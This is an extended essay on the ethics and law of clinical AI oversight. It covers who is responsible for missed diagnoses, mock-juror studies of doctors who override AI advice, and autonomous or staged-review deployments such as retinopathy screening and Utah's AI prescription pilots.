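Suppose an endoscopist who has used detection software for years overlooks an adenoma that the software also failed to mark. Two years later the patient has bowel cancer and asks who is responsible. The patient may be asking who deserves the blame (moral responsibility), who has to pay compensation (legal liability), or who should explain what went wrong. These need not be the same person, since a hospital may have to pay for a mistake it did not make, and a doctor may be able to explain a mistake that was not her fault.

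Defenders of the override view tend to assign all of this to the clinician, because she had the last word.

### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither can be morally responsible or liable for what a learning machine, such as a neural network, does, because neither can predict it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

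The software can't answer for an error. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that a responsible agent must be able to deliberate and be aware of its decisions as its own, and that AI systems lack this awareness. A hospital may suspend or reprogram a faulty tool to prevent further harm, but blaming it would be pointless.

A clinician who can override the tool seems to close the responsibility gap. She can't predict the tool's output any better than its developers can, but she doesn't need to, because she sees the output before it takes effect, and the decision is hers if she accepts it.

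The power to override an AI system makes a clinician morally responsible only for errors that a competent clinician in her position could have caught. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion they were shown was wrong. It would be odd to blame one radiologist for a mistake that most of her experienced colleagues would also have made.

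The gap may also be narrower than Matthias thought. A vaccine manufacturer can't predict which patients will have a severe reaction, but it is still responsible for finding out how common such reactions are and warning doctors about them. Similarly, developers who can't predict an individual output can test a tool on thousands of patients and measure how often it is wrong. They deserve blame if they release a poorly tested tool, and a hospital deserves blame if it uses the tool on patients unlike those in the tests. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the rare mistakes that a well-tested, properly used tool still makes and no clinician could have noticed, but the same is true of many harms in medicine that don't involve AI.

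### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Some critics worry more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M.C. Elish examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and describes how people may attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

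According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish argues that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people that human judgement can always override automation, when in practice several parties share control and it is harder to tell who is accountable.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to British medicine. They imagine a tool that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. Guidance from the National Health Service in England nevertheless says that a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The doctor draws liability away from the other people involved,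 as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a group of hospitals, declares an interest because he could bear this kind of liability himself.

The article explains why an injured patient in England would usually sue over the doctor's conduct. To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. The doctor's employer then has to pay under vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work.

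A claim against the software company is much harder. The patient would have to identify a defect in a program that even experts may not understand. Software apparently doesn't count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 unless it comes with hardware, and the Act's test for defects applies at the date of supply, which leaves out later updates. The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time. A doctor who loses a case may ask the company to contribute, but she would have similar trouble proving her claim, and the company may have excluded such claims in its contract.

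So the clinician's power to override the tool gives the patient someone to sue, but it doesn't guarantee compensation. A hospital is vicariously liable only if its employee did something wrong. If any reasonable endocrinologist would have accepted the tool's mistaken all-clear, the patient has no negligence claim against her, and the hospital isn't vicariously liable. The patient could still claim that the hospital trained its staff badly, or sue the software company.

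Lawton and colleagues also worry about the effect on doctors. Clinicians involved in an error can become "second victims" who suffer depression, post-traumatic stress or worse. Learning from the error can help them cope, but they can learn little from a mistake that nobody can explain, except perhaps to stop using the tool.

### The cost of disagreeing with the tool

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop is shifting responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. If a clinician must approve every output, she has approved every error that reaches a patient, and people can blame her for not catching it. She becomes responsible for a system she didn't design and often can't examine. Lawton and colleagues point to a commercial incentive for this arrangement, since a company can bring a tool to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as support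 for a clinician rather than as a diagnostic device.

In the thyroid case, following the tool risks a needless biopsy, while overriding it risks a late diagnosis for which the endocrinologist may be liable. Suppose the same disagreement arises with 100 patients, and the endocrinologist is right about 97 of them. If she overrides the tool every time, she spares 97 people a needless biopsy but delays three cancer diagnoses. Whether overriding is better for patients overall depends on how much harm the biopsies and the delays cause. But the three patients may sue her, while the 97 will probably never know she spared them a biopsy. If she follows the tool every time, fewer patients are likely to sue, even if more patients are worse off.

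This gives her a reason to defer even when she is fairly sure the tool is wrong, so it is separate from automation bias. She can still override the tool, but doing so exposes her to a risk that she mostly avoids by following it.

This arrangement may also be unfair when the clinician has come to trust the tool because of its record. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, asking whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop if the AI was right the last 20 times and then fails, and the physician is the one who gets sued.

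### What mock jurors think of doctors who override

Whether overriding the AI is the riskier choice depends partly on how courts judge it. Legal scholars had warned that American law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours doctors who provide standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors would favour those doctors too.

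Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. The researchers had 1,356 participants after excluding people for reasons such as misunderstanding the story or taking the survey twice.

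| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended the standard dose** | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| **AI recommended the nonstandard dose** | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.90 points, while rejecting nonstandard advice lowered it by only 0.54. Two effects explain the difference. Doctors who agreed with the AI scored 1.22 points higher than those who went against it, whether they gave the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) or the nonstandard one. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected standard advice therefore lost both amounts, while one who rejected nonstandard advice lost 1.22 points for disagreeing with the AI but gained 0.68 for giving the standard dose.

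So these participants gave more weight to agreement with the AI than to standard care. Hindsight may have influenced them, since the AI advice that doctors rejected was right for the patient.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not on juries. Rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by 0.71 points among the Americans, 0.51 among the German public and 0.72 among the German physicians. When the advice was nonstandard, none of the groups rated accepting it significantly differently from rejecting it.

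The pattern held up but was weaker. Among the Americans, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, down from 1.22. This may be because attitudes have changed since 2020 or because the questions were slightly different. The average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in every condition, so participants generally thought a reasonable doctor could have made any of these choices.

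Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included one in a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient:

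| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI more harshly than one who had no AI. Telling them that half of the tool's alarms were false removed this difference in the brain case but changed little in the cancer case. The researchers did not test a tool whose alarms are nearly always right, and disclosing such a tool's error rate might make the radiologist look worse.

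Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge her errors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had breached the duty of care if she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand. Reading every scan twice takes time, though, and AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, notes that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem. Baird thinks that the penalty for disagreeing with the AI is already too high, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

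These experiments are simpler than real lawsuits. At trial, jurors would hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, and an American judge may end a case early if the doctor clearly followed standard care.

It is hard to say how the endocrinologist would be judged. Standard care for an apparently benign cyst is presumably to leave it alone, so in Tobia and colleagues' terms she rejected nonstandard advice, and participants judged that fairly leniently. But if the nodule turned out to be cancer, she would also resemble the radiologist who missed what the AI had found. She can improve her position by recording her own opinion before she looks at the tool's.

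### The duty to explain

The endocrinologist can tell the patient why she thinks the nodule is a cyst if she overrides the tool, but if she accepts its warning despite her first impression, she may be able to say only that the tool is usually right.

*The Physician's Conundrum*, an essay on the legal commentary site Verdict, imagines an AI diagnosing pancreatic cancer in a patient with abdominal pain and weight loss. The patient asks why, and learns that 99.9 per cent of people with the same results had this cancer. That correlation doesn't explain what in this patient's body led to the diagnosis. A human colleague who gave a second opinion could explain their reasoning and respond to criticism. The essay argues that a doctor who guesses at the software's reasons breaches the duty to be truthful, and that it is also wrong to ask the patient to choose between a recommendation with reasons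 and one without.

Verdicchio and Perin hold that patients have a right to an explanation because they can't otherwise give informed consent. This is one of their main reasons for rejecting full automation in medicine. They concede that doctors often don't know why a conventional treatment works either, but think AI is opaque in a different way, because nobody can reconstruct how it got from the patient's data to the result.

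This difference may matter more after an error than before treatment. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy mainly needs to know how often the tool is right about people like her, which she could learn from good trials. *The Physician's Conundrum* itself proposes such trials as a basis for trusting software that nobody fully understands. A patient whose cancer the tool missed wants to know why, and she can't learn that from an error rate. The endocrinologist could have overridden the tool, so she can explain why she relied on it, but only its developers, or an investigator with access to the data, could discover why it failed.

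### When a doctor may trust what she cannot inspect

One reply to all these worries is that doctors have long answered for decisions based on tests they can't inspect. Lawton and colleagues mention machines that automatically interpret the heart's electrical activity and whose workings clinicians can't easily inspect. Few people think it unfair to hold a doctor responsible for how she uses the result.

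The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't help the override view. If a laboratory reports a false potassium level and nothing about the patient suggests a mistake, people normally ask what went wrong at the laboratory rather than blame the doctor who acted on the result. And no one considers a faulty analyser acceptable just because the doctor was free to ignore the number.

Verdicchio and Perin propose a rule they call the "principle of confidence". In a shared activity, each person may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly and need not check them constantly. A surgeon, for instance, doesn't supervise everything the rest of the team does, but she must act if there are clear signs that someone is failing. Similarly, a doctor could normally rely on a certified tool without being at fault if it turned out to be wrong. She would have a duty to contradict it if she had serious,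 concrete doubts about the result, and she could not rely on it for a purpose outside its authorisation.

This rule is fairer than holding her responsible for every error, and it gives her a reason to stay alert. But Verdicchio and Perin recognise that it assumes, perhaps prematurely, that AI tools are normally reliable, and that a doctor may have to examine an output quite closely before she sees signs of error. Software that highlights the suspicious part of an image could even draw her attention away from the real tumour.

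They also make an exception for systems too opaque for users to follow their reasoning. They consider confidence in such systems imprudent and suggest that the doctor decide independently of them. Many image-reading tools are this opaque, so the exception could exclude much of the software for which the rule would be useful. Evidence that a tool performs well on similar patients might be a better test of whether she may rely on it.

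### Dividing responsibility among developer, hospital and clinician

Many people can contribute to a single missed diagnosis. Verdicchio and Perin describe software that detects malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The scanner may fail to record the malformation, or the program that cleans up the image may remove it. The malformation may disappear when the software adjusts the scan to match an average brain, or it may affect a feature that the researchers chose not to measure. The classifier may malfunction, or the clinician may wrongly reject a correct result. If the system uses deep learning, the people who chose its settings or supplied its training data could also be at fault. Verdicchio and Perin therefore reject schemes that assign liability to either "the clinician" or "the developer" according to how automated the tool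 is. They admit that it would be difficult to prove who caused a particular harm.

Radiologists disagree about how to divide responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pool the risk through insurance, so that the patient would not have to prove which of them was at fault. Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the software could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending one, such as insulin. The doctor and patient would then make a decision they understood. It would be fairer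 to hold the doctor responsible for that decision, and the manufacturer would answer for false predictions under product liability law.

Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that the idea of the physician's final responsibility no longer fits the way medicine works. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians to oversee AI. If other people took over part of that oversight, it would be reasonable for them to take on part of the responsibility too.

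European law is moving some liability towards manufacturers. In 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive and gave member states until December 2026 to implement it. The directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers defects introduced by updates under the manufacturer's control. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one, provided the patient has shown that a defect is likely. Under these rules, a patient whose cancer was missed because of a defective thyroid tool could claim against its manufacturer, even if the endocrinologist had done nothing wrong.

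## Can a clinical AI system be ethical when no clinician checks each output?

If a patient can bring a claim against the manufacturer of a faulty thyroid tool, someone can be held accountable for its errors even when no clinician has approved its output. This weakens one argument for requiring a human in the loop, which is that someone must be accountable for errors. A single ethical system that worked without a human in the loop would show that one isn't necessary.

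Some machines have treated patients for decades without a clinician checking each decision. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, too quickly for a cardiologist to review the decision. Few people think this makes the device unethical. Someone who believes a human in the loop is necessary could reply that a defibrillator follows rules that engineers wrote and that a doctor can adjust for each patient, whereas a machine learning system derives its own rules. That reply would limit the claim to systems that learn.

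### Reading spine scans without a radiologist

In *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the radiologist from the task of grading MRI scans for lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the passages in the lower spine that can press on the nerves. Most patients with the condition have lower back pain, and many eventually have an MRI scan. A radiologist then grades how narrow the central canal and the smaller passages beside it are at each level of the spine. The work is slow and repetitive, and radiologists do not all use the same grading system.

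A team at the National University Hospital and its medical school in Singapore built a program called Spine AI to do the grading. It draws a box on the scan around each region it has measured. The radiologist can change the grades, and the program then writes the report.

The team measured agreement between readers with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck. If *p* is the share of scans on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

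kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Trainee and general radiologists scored a kappa of about 0.6 without Spine AI and 0.9 with it, which matched a specialist spine radiologist. If two readers would agree on half the scans by chance, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on 80 per cent of scans, and a kappa of 0.9 means 95 per cent. The team also reported that the program itself performed comparably to specialists.

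Reading time fell from about 10 minutes to 3. Singapore performs around 67,000 of these scans a year, so saving 7 minutes on each would free about 7,800 hours, worth up to S$780,000 at S$100 an hour.

These figures come from a version with the radiologist still in the loop. Removing the radiologist would save only the remaining 3 minutes per scan, or about 3,350 hours and S$335,000 a year. Singapore could therefore keep its human check and still get most of the benefit.

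The trade-off is different where no radiologist can spare even three minutes. Muyskens and colleagues point out that patients in some countries wait months for a diagnosis, and that some scans go unread because the backlog is so long. Without a machine's reading, those patients would get no reading at all. They call this an opportunity cost of resisting automation, meaning a benefit people give up by choosing something else, and they think the debate about medical AI has neglected it.

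### Four conditions for removing a person

Muyskens and colleagues list three criteria for taking a human out of the loop:

1. The system performs the task at least as well as human experts do.
2. An error would pose little risk to patients.
3. Automation would greatly improve people's well-being through its speed, accuracy and lower cost.

In their abstract, Muyskens and colleagues add that the task must not be "essentially or importantly human". Their list of conditions omits this one, but they discuss the idea when they describe measuring spinal canals as mundane and repetitive. Radiologists often never meet the patients whose scans they read, so the arguments from trust and humane care give little reason to keep a radiologist in the loop for this task. They think removing the radiologist is permissible, and even desirable, when all the conditions hold.

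Muyskens and colleagues find that few of the usual objections to medical AI apply to this program. It is fairly transparent because the boxes show where it measured. The developers trained it on scans from Chinese, Malay, Indian and white patients, which gives some reason to expect it to work for those groups, though Muyskens and colleagues want more testing elsewhere. A surgeon or orthopaedist would still decide on treatment and be responsible for that decision.

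The evidence for the first criterion is promising but incomplete. A high kappa shows that readers agree, but they may agree on a wrong grade. The kappa of 0.9 also comes from radiologists using the program, so it does not show how well the program would do uncorrected. James Hallinan, one of the paper's five authors, helped build Spine AI, which is a good reason for an independent test. His team recommended keeping the radiologist at the centre of the process and doubted that radiologists or other clinicians would accept full automation. Muyskens and colleagues acknowledge these limits and make their argument about a likely future version of the program.

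If that version proves as accurate as a specialist, requiring a general radiologist to check its grades could do harm, because the radiologist might overturn more correct grades than wrong ones.

### How much depends on low risk

Much of the argument depends on the claim that an error would do little harm. If Spine AI reported severe narrowing in a healthy spine, a surgeon would still compare the report with the patient's symptoms and look at the scan before operating. The patient also sees a clinician before and after the scan, and surgery is not always the preferred treatment. Muyskens and colleagues reasonably conclude that such an error would probably have little effect beyond some added expense.

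Muyskens and colleagues say less about the opposite error, in which the program grades a badly narrowed canal as normal. The patient may then never reach a surgeon who could notice the mistake. The condition is not life-threatening, as they emphasise, but the patient could spend months in pain or be treated for something else.

A radiologist can also notice things that nobody asked about. An MRI of the lower back may show a tumour or an infection, and a program that only measures narrowing would not report either. Spine AI could match a specialist at grading stenosis and still be a poor replacement for the specialist's reading of the whole scan. A hospital could add software that looks for other diseases, but it would need evidence for that software too.

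The low risk also depends on a surgeon being available. Muyskens and colleagues say automation matters most in low- and middle-income countries, but they admit that these countries may lack MRI machines and surgeons as well as radiologists. Where surgeons are scarce, a wrong report is more likely to go unnoticed, and a correct one is less likely to lead to an operation. Errors may therefore not be least dangerous where automation would shorten waits the most.

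Muyskens and colleagues anticipate the objection that a surgeon who makes the final decision is still a human in the loop. They accept that people remain in other loops, but they aim to remove some humans from one. They think this matters because it challenges the belief that nobody should ever do so.

This is a fair reply, but it makes Spine AI a weak counterexample to the claim that a human in the loop is necessary. If a surgeon examines the scan before acting on the report, a clinician has checked the output before it affects treatment. The report goes unchecked only when the patient's clinician cannot read an MRI or does not look at it. The argument does show that the check need not come from a radiologist or happen when the program produces its grade.

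### Patients who have no specialist

In a 2024 review, two legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa first consider places where nobody is available to check an AI system's output. They define a low-resource setting narrowly, as one without enough medical experts. They give the example of Ubenwa, an application that has detected birth asphyxia (a lack of oxygen around the time of birth) in rural Nigeria with no medical expert present. Health services in remote parts of India have used software to detect malaria because they lack specialists who can examine blood under a microscope.

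The scholars first ask who could serve as the human in the loop. In the literature they reviewed, that person's job is usually to correct errors, explain results, protect patients' values and take responsibility. Only a medical expert could do all this for a medical system, but health services in these places use the software because they have no such expert. Requiring one would in practice mean forbidding the software or ignoring the rule.

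They then appeal to the right to health, which covers both the quality of care and access to it. A government does not satisfy this right if the care it offers is unsafe or if people cannot get it. They propose to secure quality and access through the human right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress. On their account, this right requires states to remove laws that unjustifiably keep people from useful applications of science, to certify and regulate those applications before anyone uses them, and to provide legal remedies for harm.

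Oversight would then move from the clinician to the state. The scholars draw on a comparison of the European Union, which regulates medical AI mainly to prevent harm, with China, which promotes it partly to widen access in rural areas. They want regulation to favour use while dealing with the risks. In terms of the four arrangements, they would give up the human in the loop but keep humans in command.

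### A lower standard for poorer patients?

This proposal seems to accept less protection for poorer patients. A woman in a remote village gets only the software, while a woman in a wealthy city also gets a specialist. If regulators in rich countries would not allow software alone at home, it is uncomfortable to recommend it for people with less power to complain.

The seriousness of the objection depends partly on the village's alternatives. Suppose a health service screens 1,000 villagers, 50 of whom have a treatable disease. A visiting specialist would find 47 of the cases, the software would find 42, and without screening nobody would find any. The software is worse than the specialist but much better than no screening. If no specialist is available, a rule requiring one would leave those 42 people undiagnosed, so it would be hard to defend as protecting them.

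But the software may also do harm that the absence of screening would not. Eight sick people get negative results, and some may then ignore symptoms that would otherwise have sent them to a hospital. If 100 healthy people also get positive results, they may spend their savings on a journey to the city. With enough errors of either kind, the villagers would be better off without the software. A comparison with no care at all therefore supports using it only if somebody has counted these harms and patients with positive results can get treatment.

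The lack of a specialist's check may also matter less than it seems. In several of the experiments on overriding, clinicians who had the final say were less accurate than the software alone. If the same were true in the city, the specialist there would reduce accuracy, though she could still explain the result and discuss treatment. The villagers would lose her company and advice, which many would value, but not accuracy.

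A state with too few doctors may also have too few regulators. Its officials might rely on a certificate from Europe or the United States, where the software's developers tested it on different patients with different equipment. The certificate would then be little evidence of how well the tool works for the villagers. The proposal needs local testing and a place to send complaints, and both cost money. A government might also treat the software as a reason to stop training doctors. That risk justifies making permission temporary and continuing to publish figures on how many patients still lack a doctor, but not withholding a useful test from people who are ill now.

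### Screening that already works without a doctor's reading

Rich countries have also allowed software to work without a clinician's check. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. The FDA has since cleared similar competing systems.

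The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would find 87 of them, miss 13, and send 90 of the others for an eye examination.

The retinopathy screening system is a better counterexample than Spine AI to the claim that a human in the loop is necessary. No clinician checks a "come back in a year" result before it takes effect, and nobody looks for the 13 missed cases until the next screening. The harm is limited because retinopathy usually develops over years and a false alarm leads only to an examination. Having family doctors check the results would not help much, since most are not trained to grade retinal photographs. Sending every photograph to an eye specialist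 might find more cases, but screening would again depend on specialists, whose shortage keeps many people with diabetes from having their eyes checked.

Using authorised software can still be unethical in some clinics. Finding the disease does little good if a clinic cannot get its patients an appointment with an eye specialist, and a clinic with a poor camera may get worse results than the trial did. Having a doctor review the photographs would not solve either problem.

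Europe has a comparable system in ChestLink, radiology software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that was certified in 2022 to report some chest X-rays by itself. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that the image is normal, and it leaves the rest to a radiologist. Danish researchers tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. It recognised about 99 per cent of the abnormal images as abnormal, but because it was so cautious, it could have reported only 28 per cent of the normal images, or about 8 per cent of all the images. A hospital that uses the software this way removes the radiologist from a small group of easy cases. In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist still read every mammogram.

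The risk would be greater in an emergency. Muyskens and colleagues report that a hospital system in Hong Kong has tried software for detecting bleeding in the brain, with no human in the loop and no parallel checks. According to its title, the study they cite tested diagnostic accuracy. Researchers can test accuracy without anyone using the results to treat patients, so the trial is weak evidence that doctors in Hong Kong have handed the task over to software.

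*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies of such software. On average, the programs detected 94.5 per cent of haemorrhages and correctly cleared 95.3 per cent of scans without one. If 100 of 1,000 emergency patients had a haemorrhage, a program this accurate would miss five or six and raise about 42 false alarms. The studies treated clinicians' readings as the correct answer, so they cannot show that the software is better than a clinician.

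Five missed haemorrhages are much worse than five missed cases of spinal stenosis, because a patient with an undetected bleed may die within hours. This software would fail the low-risk criterion in a hospital with a radiologist on duty. In a hospital with no radiologist at night, it could still be right to let the software call in a surgeon, since delay is dangerous too. It would be much harder to justify sending a patient home based on the software's all-clear. The same program can therefore be suitable for one use without a check and unsuitable for another, so a hospital has to decide which outputs may take effect unchecked.

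### Prescriptions in Utah

The best-known recent attempt to do without a clinician's approval is in Utah, where the state lets Doctronic, a New York company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow this. Utah waived the requirements through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test a product, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

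In the first phase of Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter of 21 April to the state's medical licensing board. Fortune (2026), by contrast, wrote in January that the AI had received clinical authority "without human oversight". The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so its results so far come from a system with a human in the loop.

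A patient who wants a renewal verifies their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software looks up the current prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment is still working. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not change it, start a new one or renew controlled substances. Complicated cases go to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one. The original list of drugs the software could renew had 191 drugs, including some psychiatric medicines.

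Doctronic argues that the present arrangement causes patients to miss medication. In its proposal, part of the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Doctronic is arguing for its own product, but the comparison with current practice is relevant. If a busy doctor would have approved a renewal without asking about side effects, software that asks about them could be safer.

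Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* gives the opposing argument. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, points out that a patient renewing a prescription may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the medicine caused it. Software can ask patients about a rash and refer them if they have one. It may be less likely to catch a symptom that the patient thinks is unimportant but a doctor would have noticed.

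### What the agreement rates show

Doctronic's physicians reported that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. For the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28 per cent of cases and referred them to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals too cautious.

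Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would approve about 655 of them and question 65. About 22 would still be unapproved after a second physician's opinion. Without a human in the loop, all 720 would go to the pharmacy.

The 97 per cent figure is generous because a second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. Another doctor might have questioned some of the 655 approvals. The physicians worked for Doctronic and reviewed the AI's recommendations rather than assessing the cases independently, so automation bias may have raised their agreement. Fierce Healthcare reports that the sample was small and that the state has started an independent review.

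Even a perfect agreement rate would not measure what happened to the patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit and planned to collect most of it in later phases. These results are encouraging for an early trial, but they do not yet satisfy the requirement that patients gain a great deal.

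### From checking everyone to checking a sample

In October 2026 Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions, which Doctronic's software does not do. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's app, which scans a patient's face, scores their acne, checks their medical history and chooses one of eight creams or gels. Both pilots reduce the physician's role in stages.

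| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each renewal before it goes out | A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out |
| 2 | A clinician reviews renewals soon after they go out | A physician reviews prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, after they go out |
| 3 | Clinicians review a random sample | A physician reviews at least 10 per cent once a month |

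Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an article by the legal scholar Michelle Mello, who writes that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second stage.

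A clinician who reviews a prescription after it has gone out is not in the loop, because the patient may already have taken the medicine. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, objects that human review in pilots that work this way becomes occasional instead of continuous.

The objection is correct about what changes, but occasional review can still be useful, because it is much better at finding a repeated fault than at catching an error in one patient's prescription. Suppose Nolla's app writes 500 prescriptions a month and five of them are seriously wrong. A physician who checks a random tenth has about a 59 per cent chance of seeing none of the five, so the check protects few individual patients. After six months the app will have written 30 wrong prescriptions, and the chance that the physician has seen none of them falls to about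 4 per cent. If the physician recognises the mistakes and can have the app corrected or stopped, the check protects later patients.

This is acceptable for an acne cream that may cause redness or peeling, especially since pharmacies sell some of the same drugs without a prescription. It would be much less acceptable for a medicine that could kill one of the five. Doctronic's list is more worrying in this respect than Nolla's, although Doctronic's patients already take the drugs and Nolla's may not. The state later removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

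The pilots also show that a clinician can be involved in name only. Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promises not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI authorises, as long as the provider has no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to punish someone for a decision they did not make, but the patient cannot tell from the name on the prescription who made that decision. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring its system and preserves injured patients' legal remedies. According to Mello, however, the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. She also worries that patients who no longer see a doctor for renewals will miss preventive care.

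In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every decision. If the pilot reaches its later stages, that reason will no longer apply, and the state will need to rely on the results. Nolla met with the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

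### Every output, every patient or every deployment

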